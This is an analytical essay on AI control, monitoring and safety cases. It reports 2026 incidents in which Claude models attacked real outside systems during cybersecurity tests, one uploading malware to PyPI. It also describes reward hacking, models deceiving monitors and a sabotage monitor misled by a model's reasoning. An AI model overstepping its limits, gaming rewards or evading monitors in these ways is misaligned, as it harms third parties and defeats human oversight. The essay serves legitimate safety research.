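Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* describes two uses for a caught escape attempt. The attempt is "legible evidence" of dangerous misalignment, which could make international cooperation or strong domestic policy more likely. Researchers could also study it in detail and use it to check their theories and techniques, which they now have to test on models with planted flaws.

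Agreeing to halt after a catch can also resolve a dispute over whether to deploy a model. If one executive thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is scheming and another thinks it is 50%, they may never agree on the number, but they can agree to deploy the model and stop if they catch it trying to escape. Redwood gives this kind of compromise as one situation in which it could be rational to deploy first and shut down after a catch. The compromise works only if the company can see an escape attempt, and it wouldn't see one if the model's outputs were silently corrected.

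Other evidence could also convince developers that a model is scheming. Redwood Research's later essay on handling known schemers lists suspicious reasoning in the chain of thought, a confession, bad behavior under artificial conditions, and the discovery that similarly trained models were scheming. The essay endorses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that misbehavior people have actually observed is likely to be more persuasive than most of these. It adds that a scheming model must act differently from an honest one at some point in order to attack, whereas the other signs may never appear.

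An audit before deployment will mostly produce the less persuasive kinds of evidence. If auditors find a hidden goal by reading activations or putting the model in a contrived situation, a skeptical board can ask whether the model would ever have acted on it.

| Defense, if the agent has a hidden goal and the defense works | What the company has to show | What a skeptic could answer |
|---|---|---|
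| Certification | An audit finding about the model | The auditors provoked it or misread it |
| Runtime detection | A request, a harmful action and a time | It was an honest mistake |
| Output correction, no records | Good outputs | There is no sign of a problem |
| Output correction, with records | Thousands of differences between raw and corrected outputs | Nearly all of them are harmless |

### Turning correction into detection

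A developer could try to recover the lost evidence by comparing the agent's own output with the corrected one. This works perfectly in the formal game of Christiano and colleagues, who treat predicting the untampered model's exact label as equivalent to runtime detection. The two are equivalent because any mismatch shows that the agent's label is wrong, and with only two possible labels, a defender who knows that one is wrong also knows the right one.

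The equivalence breaks down for canonical answers, because an honest model will sometimes differ from those too.

Suppose harmless differences occur once in a thousand requests, which would be very few for code. Over ten million requests, the comparison would produce about 10,000 harmless flags and one real one. The theorem on correcting linear functions allows even more harmless differences, since the supplied model can be wrong on 1% of inputs. At that rate, there would be about 100,000 harmless flags for the same real one.

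If harmless differences occur independently, their number will typically vary by about 100 from one batch of ten million requests to the next, so counting the flags won't reveal one extra flag.

Reading the flags is slow and not very reliable. At ten minutes each, 10,000 flags would take one person about 40 working weeks. If one flag is real sabotage, and the reviewer recognizes real sabotage nine times in ten and mistakes a harmless difference for sabotage one time in a hundred, the review would produce about 100 false accusations and probably also catch the real case. A board that heard about any one of these accusations would be right to assume it was a false alarm.

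### Running the uncorrected model again

The developer has a better option if it keeps each full request along with the agent's own output. It can rerun the uncorrected agent on the flagged requests offline, where the agent's code can't reach a real payment system.

Suppose an honest agent leaves a hole in this kind of login check one time in fifty, while the saboteur leaves one nearly every time it sees the cue. If the developer reruns each flagged request 20 times, an honest mistake will almost never recur in half the reruns, but the sabotage will recur in nearly all of them. Rerunning all 10,000 flagged requests takes 200,000 runs, or 2% of the original ten million.

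A recurring hole could still come from an ordinary weakness in the agent's knowledge of security. To find out, the developer can change one detail of the request at a time. If the hole appears no matter which detail changes, the agent probably doesn't know how to write a login check. If it disappears as soon as the request mentions a human reviewer, an innocent explanation is much less plausible. This requires an automated test that recognizes the hole, so it works better for login checks than for research advice.

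In September 2026, Anthropic published a study that used this method on real misbehavior. Its Claude models had broken into outside organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written in their reasoning that the systems they were attacking were part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely believed them.

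Researchers then reran the models from various points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the behavior of one model, Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their actions reckless.

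In July, Anthropic pointed out that its newest model stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real. In the reruns, that model usually kept going, so the original outcome may have been luck.

If a corrector had replaced the models' actions with harmless ones and kept no record, the researchers would have had nothing to rerun. Building a similar situation from scratch is a poor substitute for rerunning the original. In 150 runs of a recreated test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, and two newer models did so about a third of the time. But in every harmful run, the model correctly regarded at least part of the situation as fake.

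### One incident in 120 million transcripts

Anthropic faced the base-rate problem on a much larger scale than in the coding-agent example. After finding a fourth incident that its first search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

That is one incident for every 2.3 million flags, far rarer than one in 10,000. The search was still feasible because a model did the reading and a break-in at a real company is fairly easy to recognize. A hidden goal that produced slightly worse code would be much harder to recognize.

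Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

One of Anthropic's monitors, which looks for sabotage in past transcripts, would probably have missed the worst incident. When Anthropic tested it, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A complete record is therefore not enough if the reviewer, human or AI, accepts the model's explanation of it.

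### Whether a catch would stop anyone

Even perfect evidence may not lead a developer to stop. Shlegeris raised this doubt in the title of a 2024 post, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* Redwood Research thinks a company might keep using a model it knows is scheming. If so, the evidence can still help the company catch later attempts.

That is a much weaker reason to want the evidence, because people would then have to rely on the monitoring.

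Competition makes a halt harder. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Such a company could accept all the evidence about its own model and still conclude that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less responsible one. It would lose much of that excuse if the evidence also persuaded its competitors or a government.

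### The warning-shot objection

The 2025 forum post *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* argues that catching misbehavior inside a company could make things worse. It claims that governments, companies and other institutions already make society hard for any single agent to take over, so in most cases where a company's safeguards would stop a misaligned AI, the outside world would have stopped it anyway. Without the safeguards, though, there would have been a moderately large public accident, which might have prompted serious action.

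With safeguards, the incident stays inside the company. The post predicts "vague, sanitized communications" that say the safety systems worked, because a frank account could threaten the company's survival. In the discussion below the post, its author compares control to a dam that holds back the floods expected every ten years but not those expected every fifty. People see the dam, build houses near the river and suffer more when the larger flood comes.

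One commenter agreed that the concern was real but doubted that control did more harm than good. The commenter argued that it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of misbehavior were to avoid looking for it. The objection depends on safeguards preventing incidents that would shock the public into acting and that carry little risk of catastrophe. A weak AI that escapes and does obvious damage would fit, but the commenter thought this unlikely, because a capable AI would wait until it had a good chance of success. If the AI instead sabotages work inside the company, the public would never see it, so it could only be caught internally.

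The author replied that it matters who gets the evidence. A safety team that catches a model may not be able to persuade its own company, let alone a government. Regulation made aviation safer only after people had died in accidents, even where specialists already knew about the problems. The author also expects AI accidents of every size, while the commenter expects few deadly public ones before it is too late.

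The strength of the objection depends on how many attempts would become public accidents without monitors. As a made-up example, suppose monitors catch 90% of attempts and 20% of catches lead to serious action, so 18% of attempts lead to action. Without monitors, suppose 30% of attempts become public accidents and 60% of those accidents lead to action, which is also 18% of attempts. If more than 30% of attempts would become public accidents, monitors make action less likely, which supports the objection. If fewer would, monitors make action more likely and also prevent damage.

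Another commenter objected to the morality of the argument. Leaving the dam unbuilt means letting the houses already by the river flood because of a guess about what other people will do later. The author answered that the post doesn't advocate deliberately creating accidents. That is fair, but anyone who followed the argument and withheld a working safeguard would still be accepting harm to some people in the hope of a useful public reaction.

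By either side's standard, silently correcting outputs would leave less evidence for a halt than monitoring would, because it would prevent the public accident and leave the company with no caught misbehavior to report.

### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

The incidents at Anthropic are a partial test of both arguments. They resemble the public accidents that the forum post describes, because the models' misbehavior had real victims and no safeguard stopped it in time. But they don't show what happens when a company finds a hidden goal, because Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, tried to conceal what they had done or tried to evade oversight.

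Anthropic learned of the four incidents only by searching its own transcripts, and not until July, although the fourth dated from January and the earliest of the other three from April. According to Anthropic, the two affected organizations that it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically in less than an hour, after 15 computers had installed and run it. The removal fits the post's prediction that the outside world would resist, but it did not alert Anthropic.

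Anthropic's reason for searching its own records supports the other side, because a public incident at a rival prompted the search. Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the incident had set off a broader shift in how AI companies think about building larger models safely.

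The prediction that communications would be vague was mostly wrong in this case. Anthropic published the transcript of its most serious incident, admitted that it had been too quick to believe the models' stated reasons, and gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation. Still, Anthropic's first account was milder than its later one. The incident might also have received much less publicity if safeguards had blocked the attempt and there had been no victims to notify.

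### What changed and what stopped

Anthropic's response included some halts, and the company had interrupted parts of its training earlier in the year for related reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the source for the February and April entries below and for how the later pauses ended.

| Activity | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Training of Claude Mythos Preview, February | Undid three days of training after the model showed signs of reward hacking |
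| Changes to training tasks, April | Froze them for about a month and found problems in over 10% of the tasks |
| Cybersecurity tests, July | Stopped them all on the day the review began, then resumed them with new monitoring |
| Riskier training tasks, summer | Paused them for several weeks; some were still on hold at the end of August |
| Internal use of Mythos 5 | Continued |
| Training of new models | Continued |

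Each halt covered a particular activity with an identifiable fault, and none stopped the company's work for long. A company loses much less by undoing three days of training than by giving up a model. In mid-August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still using Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and other work, along with a stronger model that it did not plan to release. Anthropic said the same week that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

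Keeping Mythos 5 was easier to defend than keeping a model known to be scheming would be. Anthropic judged that the misbehavior was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack, and that the company's normal safeguards would add protection. The decision therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it caught a model pursuing a hidden goal.

Anthropic also learned something about its training method from the incidents, which it could not have done if the outputs had been silently corrected. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that rewarded accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. The company chose the other version because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between training runs.

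After the incidents, researchers took a partly trained copy of the model and gave it a wider range of such tasks. That copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave the tasks out. The evidence justified changing the training but did not fully explain what had gone wrong, because the company never found a single root cause.

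OpenAI slowed its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cybersecurity capabilities. Chief executive Sam Altman also linked the decision to capabilities outpacing safety and alignment. The delay was short. At the start of September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would soon release Astra broadly but initially limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

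### From one company's evidence to a general slowdown

On September 12, after a summer of public incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow how fast they improve their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it.

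A company can support a slowdown without slowing its own work. METR's November report, which The Indian Express describes, estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Most of the period METR measured came before Amodei's call for a slowdown, so the estimate doesn't show that the call had no effect. But Anthropic finished training three new internal models between July and October, so the misbehavior it found in July did not stop it from training stronger models.

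Later in November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether anyone could safely release their companies' strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said the most advanced models increasingly concealed their reasoning and sometimes gave deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders wanted to halt training, while others thought the problem was fixable.

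OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for a recent model so that it could strengthen security. Neither company announced a halt to training in its reply.

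The employees' accounts are worrying, but they are less useful to outsiders than Anthropic's September assessment. That assessment came with a transcript that other researchers could examine, and it described experiments that led the company to change its view. The November report gave the recollections of unnamed employees. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Representative Greg Casar saying that the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. A hearing could help, but lawmakers would also need the records behind the testimony to judge whether a model had deceived its monitors or had only explained itself badly.

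METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. This access would partly address the worry about who holds the evidence, because a company's safety team would no longer be the only group able to interpret caught misbehavior.

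Some evidence doesn't depend on the companies. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) draws on more than 183,000 transcripts that people posted on X and identifies 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The count includes misbehavior that the models didn't try to hide, and it covers only what users noticed and chose to post. It could easily miss a hidden goal that affected one request in ten million. If developers silently corrected outputs before users saw them, this evidence would disappear too.

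## What safety case each defense can support

A company that wants to keep using its coding agent needs to argue, with evidence, that the agent is safe enough for its work. Each defense could support a different part of that argument.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk from a scheming model into three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome, if it schemes).

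If the three factors have made-up values of 50%, 10% and 2%, the risk is their product, 0.1%, and halving any one factor halves it. Certification lowers the second factor and runtime detection lowers the third. Output correction also lowers the third, because it replaces the model's outputs even if the model is still scheming. Without any defense, the first factor is low if the model is too weak to scheme, and the third is low if it is too weak to do much damage.

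Balesni and colleagues propose three main arguments. Two rest on the model's limited abilities (it can't scheme, or can't cause serious harm by scheming) and the third on control. They use evidence that the model is aligned only to support these arguments, because they think the science is too immature for alignment to be a main argument. They also expect numerical estimates of these factors to be badly calibrated, so the formula is more useful for organizing an argument than for calculating risk.

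| Defense | Claim | Evidence | Step most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | The model has no hidden goal | A search found none, and the same search finds planted goals | Natural hidden goals may not resemble planted ones |
| Runtime detection | Safeguards would stop a model with a hidden goal before it did serious harm | A red team tried to get past the safeguards and failed | The model may attack better than the red team did |
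| Correction with a proof | The outputs are about as safe as a clean model's | A theorem and a measured error rate | The task may lack the structure that the theorem requires |
| Correction without a proof | The method removes hidden goals, whether or not anyone has found them | It removed planted goals | It may not remove goals of other kinds |

### Arguing from a model's internals

In 2024, Roger Grosse sketched three safety cases for Anthropic to find out what a real one would require. The sketches concern a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe. Its developer can't rule out that it could sabotage the company's work, behave differently in tests than in deployment, or undermine the oversight of other models. All the experimental results in the sketches are imaginary, and Grosse judged that none of the three fully addresses the risk of sabotage.

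The sketch closest to certification uses interpretability. The developer trains a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool to break the model's activations into *features*, patterns that tend to appear when the model processes a particular concept. A weaker model labels the features, and researchers pick out those related to deception, secret agendas and harmful plans. Some, such as deception, are only moderately concerning because they can be active in harmless conversations. Others, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should be rare enough that the developer can end a session whenever one becomes active.

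The developer then makes two claims.

1. The model can't sabotage the company or undermine oversight without activating features that end the session and lead to an investigation.
2. The model can't behave one way in tests and another way in deployment without the developer finding out.

The first claim is about runtime detection, so even this sketch relies on more than examining the model before deployment. If features of high concern activate more than a handful of times in use, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

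To support the second claim, researchers try to control what the model believes about its situation. They give it the same test twice, once with a preface describing an unmonitored conversation with a real person and once with one describing a test. Each time, they try to make the model believe the preface by adjusting features that seem to track whether it treats a statement as true. A model that was hiding an ability or a goal should act differently when it believes nobody is watching. In the imagined results, the model performs about equally well both times and never takes a tempting opportunity to misbehave. If this worked, it would address the problem of models behaving well because they recognize tests.

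### Validating the detector on planted flaws

Grosse imagines three main checks on the method. Researchers first apply it to three model organisms that represent the most plausible kinds of malicious model. Features of concern activate every time one of these models misbehaves and stay inactive in harmless situations. Switching the features off prevents the misbehavior, which indicates that they help cause it rather than just accompany it.

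The second check is for missing features. Researchers measure how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor and how many the autoencoder needs to learn a feature. If the smallest reliable backdoor takes 500 examples and the autoencoder needs 50, the autoencoder would have to train on at least a tenth of the model's training data, and preferably more, to learn the backdoor's features. The check assumes that a flaw that arises naturally needs at least as many examples as one planted efficiently.

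Finally, a red team builds misaligned models and a blue team runs the whole procedure on them. The red team knows the procedure but not which features the blue team is watching, and it must plausibly explain how each flaw could have arisen in training. In the sketch, the blue team catches every one.

Success on three model organisms is weak statistical evidence. A method that works on only 37% of malicious models would succeed on all three about one time in twenty. Well-chosen organisms might be more informative than a random sample, but then the argument depends on the judgment of whoever chose them.

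The feature for harmful intent might also activate when the model writes about a villain such as Voldemort. If it misfired on only one request in a million, the coding agent's ten million requests would produce about ten false activations. That is more than a handful, so the developer would have to withdraw an honest model or relax its rule.

Other steps could fail too. Adjusting the truth features might produce activations so unusual that the model detects something is wrong. Labeling subtle features might require a model that could itself undermine oversight. The criterion for winning the game is also unclear. If the blue team loses the first round, then improves its method and wins the rest, the method may be sound or may only be fitted to the red team's habits.

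The model organisms might not resemble a naturally misaligned model. This is the most serious weakness because both the feature checks and the red-team game depend on the model organisms.

### Keeping measurements out of training

All three sketches assume that the developer does not train against any measurement the safety case will need, unless such training is part of the case's design. If training penalized the deception feature, the model might learn to deceive without activating it, and a low reading would no longer be good evidence of honesty. This rule can prevent a developer with a good detector from using it to train away the problems it finds. Grosse suggests that a weaker version might be enough.

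Anthropic has had trouble following a similar rule for the chain of thought. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's August account of accidentally exposing some of its models' reasoning to the process that calculated rewards. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Mythos 5. It had believed it had fixed almost all such leaks, and then found more.

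According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks the leaks made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor, though Anthropic saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. A safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning therefore needs good records of what the training process had access to.

### Arguing from the incentives in training

A developer could argue that training did not incentivize a hidden goal, rather than search the finished model for one. Grosse's third sketch makes this argument for a model that monitors or evaluates other models. The argument is much narrower than a certificate because it covers one stage of training and one kind of misbehavior, strategic deception.

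The experiment starts with a model whose scratchpad is hidden from the process that assigns rewards. Researchers then adjust the model until it reasons deceptively in 10% to 90% of cases.

1. On average, honest answers earn higher rewards than deceptive ones.
2. No particular type of deception earns more than the average honest answer.
3. Deception becomes less common as training continues.

If all three hold, this stage of training probably doesn't encourage deception. To conclude that the finished model is trustworthy, the developer must also assume that the model wasn't systematically deceptive before this stage, that training would reward hidden deceptive reasoning only if it also rewarded deception in the scratchpad, and that any increase in deception in deployment would also appear in training. Grosse considers these assumptions plausible but not certain.

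The last assumption is especially doubtful for a hidden goal with a rare trigger. For example, training might make a model better at planning, and the model might use that ability to scheme only in situations that training never included.

Training that is neutral toward deception could also leave some of it in place. Grosse notes that an evaluator that is deceptive 1% of the time can change an evaluation's results by at most 1%, which may be acceptable. But a monitor that is deceptive only about code for payment systems could have a low average rate of deception and still approve the one request where the agent leaves a security hole.

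### Arguing from control

In the control sketch, the model might be malicious, and the safety case relies on safeguards that a red team has tested. If the tests go well, the developer can argue that the model is unlikely to do serious harm without a substantial chance of being caught first.

Grosse separates the risk into the chance that the model is misaligned and the chance of catastrophe if it is. Certification has to determine the first, while the control argument limits only the second.

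The hardest step is getting the model to attack as well as it can during the tests. If it holds back, the safeguards look stronger than they are. The argument also applies only where the safeguards do, so it gives little assurance about what would happen if someone stole the model. And a developer might have to delay a deployment because its monitor isn't accurate enough, even with essentially no concrete evidence that the model is dangerous.

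Grosse wants safety procedures to catch malicious behavior in the act as well as prevent catastrophe. The developer could then improve its procedures and warn others that certain training methods tend to produce severe misalignment. In the control sketch, the developer halts the deployment and publishes a report after a confirmed catch.

A safety case can succeed without revealing that the model is malicious. A malicious model might behave well indefinitely to avoid being shut down. The deployment would be safe, as the developer had argued, but nobody would learn that the training method had produced a malicious model.

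### A case from correction with a proof

Correction can support a safety case without anyone identifying a threat. Suppose that, whatever came before, the probability of any event involving the next corrected output differs by at most η from what it would be with the canonical model. Then over N outputs,

P(harm with the corrected outputs) ≤ P(harm with the canonical model) + Nη.

Using a suspect model instead of the canonical one therefore adds at most Nη to the risk, whether or not the suspect model has a hidden goal.

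This conclusion has three premises: measured accuracy on ordinary inputs, a task with the structure that the theorem requires, and a benign canonical model.

For a task without a formula, such as writing code, the canonical model would probably be one produced by honest training. The developer would then have to certify the training method instead of a particular model, by showing that honest training doesn't produce hidden goals. A developer who could show this would need output correction mainly to protect against tampering.

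Consensus sampling doesn't require structure, but a safety case based on it would need a reason to believe that enough of the models are safe, such as evidence that they don't share a flaw.

### A case from correction without a proof

An empirical method can run without identifying a threat, but a safety case for it needs known threats on which somebody has tested it.

A developer may need many test cases to show that a method is reliable. If a method succeeds on all of n independent test cases, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar cases is below roughly 3/n. Claiming a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 successes in a row. Three hundred variations on one backdoor wouldn't count as 300 independent cases, because a method that worked on one would probably work on them all.

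The second-backdoor method that Huang and colleagues tested worked in 35 of 40 scored runs. If it worked equally often against hidden goals, a 10% chance that the coding agent had one would fall to about 1.25% after treatment. That would be a useful reduction, but the estimate depends heavily on that assumption, which is uncertain because the experiments used planted triggers in a single model.

The best test cases would be hidden goals that developers had caught in real models. A company that silently corrected every output would never collect any, so it would have to rely on planted flaws or on cases that other companies had caught. Even a developer that prefers correction therefore has a reason to want somebody to run monitors.

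### From three pillars to nine pathways

Anthropic began with a plan much like the one Balesni and colleagues outlined. It hoped to argue separately that a model wasn't capable of catastrophic sabotage, didn't intend it, and would be stopped if it tried. The three arguments would be very reassuring if they were independent.

Bowman says none of the three was strong enough for current models. Without monitoring, models could already do "a lot of quite scary things", so the capability argument was doubtful. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malicious intentions, but couldn't rule out that some unusual context might make a model depart from its normal behavior. The control argument needed monitoring infrastructure that Anthropic didn't fully have.

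*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not completely negligible risk of sabotage that would contribute to a later catastrophe. The report identified nine pathways to such an outcome, including tampering with safety research, stealing the model's own weights and sabotaging government decisions. For each pathway, it combined evidence from a few dozen smaller claims.

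Listing the pathways to harm made the argument easier to check. It also revealed practical problems, including a file-permissions issue that nobody had been tracking and that proved important to two or three of the pathways. But the argument covers only the pathways on the list, and a model could cause harm in a way that nobody thought to include.

The conclusion relies on all three kinds of evidence. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that the model had no coherent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They didn't consider these general points sufficient, so they analyzed each pathway separately. An internal team and METR both endorsed the risk level but questioned some of the reasoning.

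Anthropic called the document a risk report because it describes the existing level of risk, whereas "safety case" might imply that the model had met a level set in advance. The report also came too late to certify the model before deployment, since Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and published the report in October.

### METR's review of the case for Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It covered eight pathways and made four general claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) graded each of them.

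| Anthropic's claim | Type of argument | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Models from its current training are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Certification, from training | Mostly agrees |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Certification, from a search | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Limited capability | Uncertain |
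| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards | Limited capability and runtime detection | Agrees |

The second claim is much less useful without the third. METR worried that the model might have recognized the tests, and it knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed.

METR also found the evidence about the model's limits weak. The main evidence against strong autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch worrying new abilities. One evaluation had found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when instructed to. Anthropic told METR that this experiment had methodological problems and probably overstated the ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the result but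 slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undiscovered problems.

METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, though it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This record is much weaker evidence against a goal with a rare trigger, or one that would matter only inside an AI company, than against frequent, obvious misbehavior.

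The conclusion depends heavily on the model's limited capabilities. Its supposed inability to hide goals supports the certification argument, and its limited planning ability makes the safeguards more convincing. If a later model were much better at hiding goals and planning, Anthropic would need new evidence to reuse either part of the argument.

A safety case also depends on where the model is used and with what safeguards. METR wanted the report to state the additional assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards. If one were, the argument about sabotage at other developers would be substantially weaker, even though the model hadn't changed.

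METR was harsher about a separate argument. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. That claim wasn't about hidden goals, but METR's conclusion adds to the doubt about whether developers can show what their models are unable to do.

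### What Anthropic's policy asks for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) expects the argument to change as models improve. It recommends that any developer whose models have serious opportunities for sabotage make a strong argument that they won't use them in ways that irreversibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe. At first, this argument can be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". Later, it will probably need some combination of the following:

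- restrictions on the model's access, along with code review;
- tests showing that the model can't carry out irreversible sabotage;
- monitoring of the model's behavior inside the company;
- evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive or sabotage.

These correspond to control, limited capability, runtime detection and a weak form of certification. The list doesn't include correcting outputs without detection.

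The policy also raises a problem that affects every kind of evidence, including audits, monitoring logs and tests of correction methods. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, a developer has to consider that those systems may have manipulated the results.

Anthropic expects to meet the sabotage standard but doesn't guarantee it. The policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that would prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

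### The 2026 reports on stronger models

Claims about safeguards can be broader than the tests behind them. Anthropic published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview in April and revised it three days later to clarify that a red-teaming exercise had tested only one key component of a monitoring system. The result might still be useful, but developers can't cite it in a safety case as a test of the whole system.

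In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests.

The August report's central claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the report's other claims would fail if this one were false. The report's argument therefore relies on limited capability even more openly than the argument for Opus 4.6 does.

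The report also distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects a model across many situations, from misalignment that depends on a particular context. A hidden goal with a rare trigger is the second kind, and Anthropic is less confident that this kind has low expected harm. Mowshowitz objects that the context could be the model's belief that it isn't being tested, which would make context-dependent misalignment at least as dangerous as pervasive misalignment.

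Anthropic also argues that its monitoring would probably catch a model before it caused a catastrophe, because the model would have to reason about its plan so much that some of the reasoning would be visible. This argument is more convincing for a long campaign than for a single act. If a monitor had a 50% chance of detecting each of ten independent steps, it would have a 99.9% chance of detecting at least one. If the coding agent acted on its hidden goal only once, the chance would be 50%.

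According to Mowshowitz, the monitoring system's second filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the real detections. Researchers then review around 50 of the remaining records a week by hand. The system may still catch a model that misbehaves often, but these figures don't support a strong claim that it would catch a single rare act.

Mowshowitz expected stronger arguments and finished the report less confident that the risk was low, leaning toward calling it "medium". The trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an outside review but hadn't.

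The evidence for limited capability is also getting weaker. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2, the stronger model it uses internally, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer capture improvements in capability. Anthropic can replace those tests with harder ones, but until it does, it has less evidence that the model's capability is limited, which the other parts of the argument depend on.
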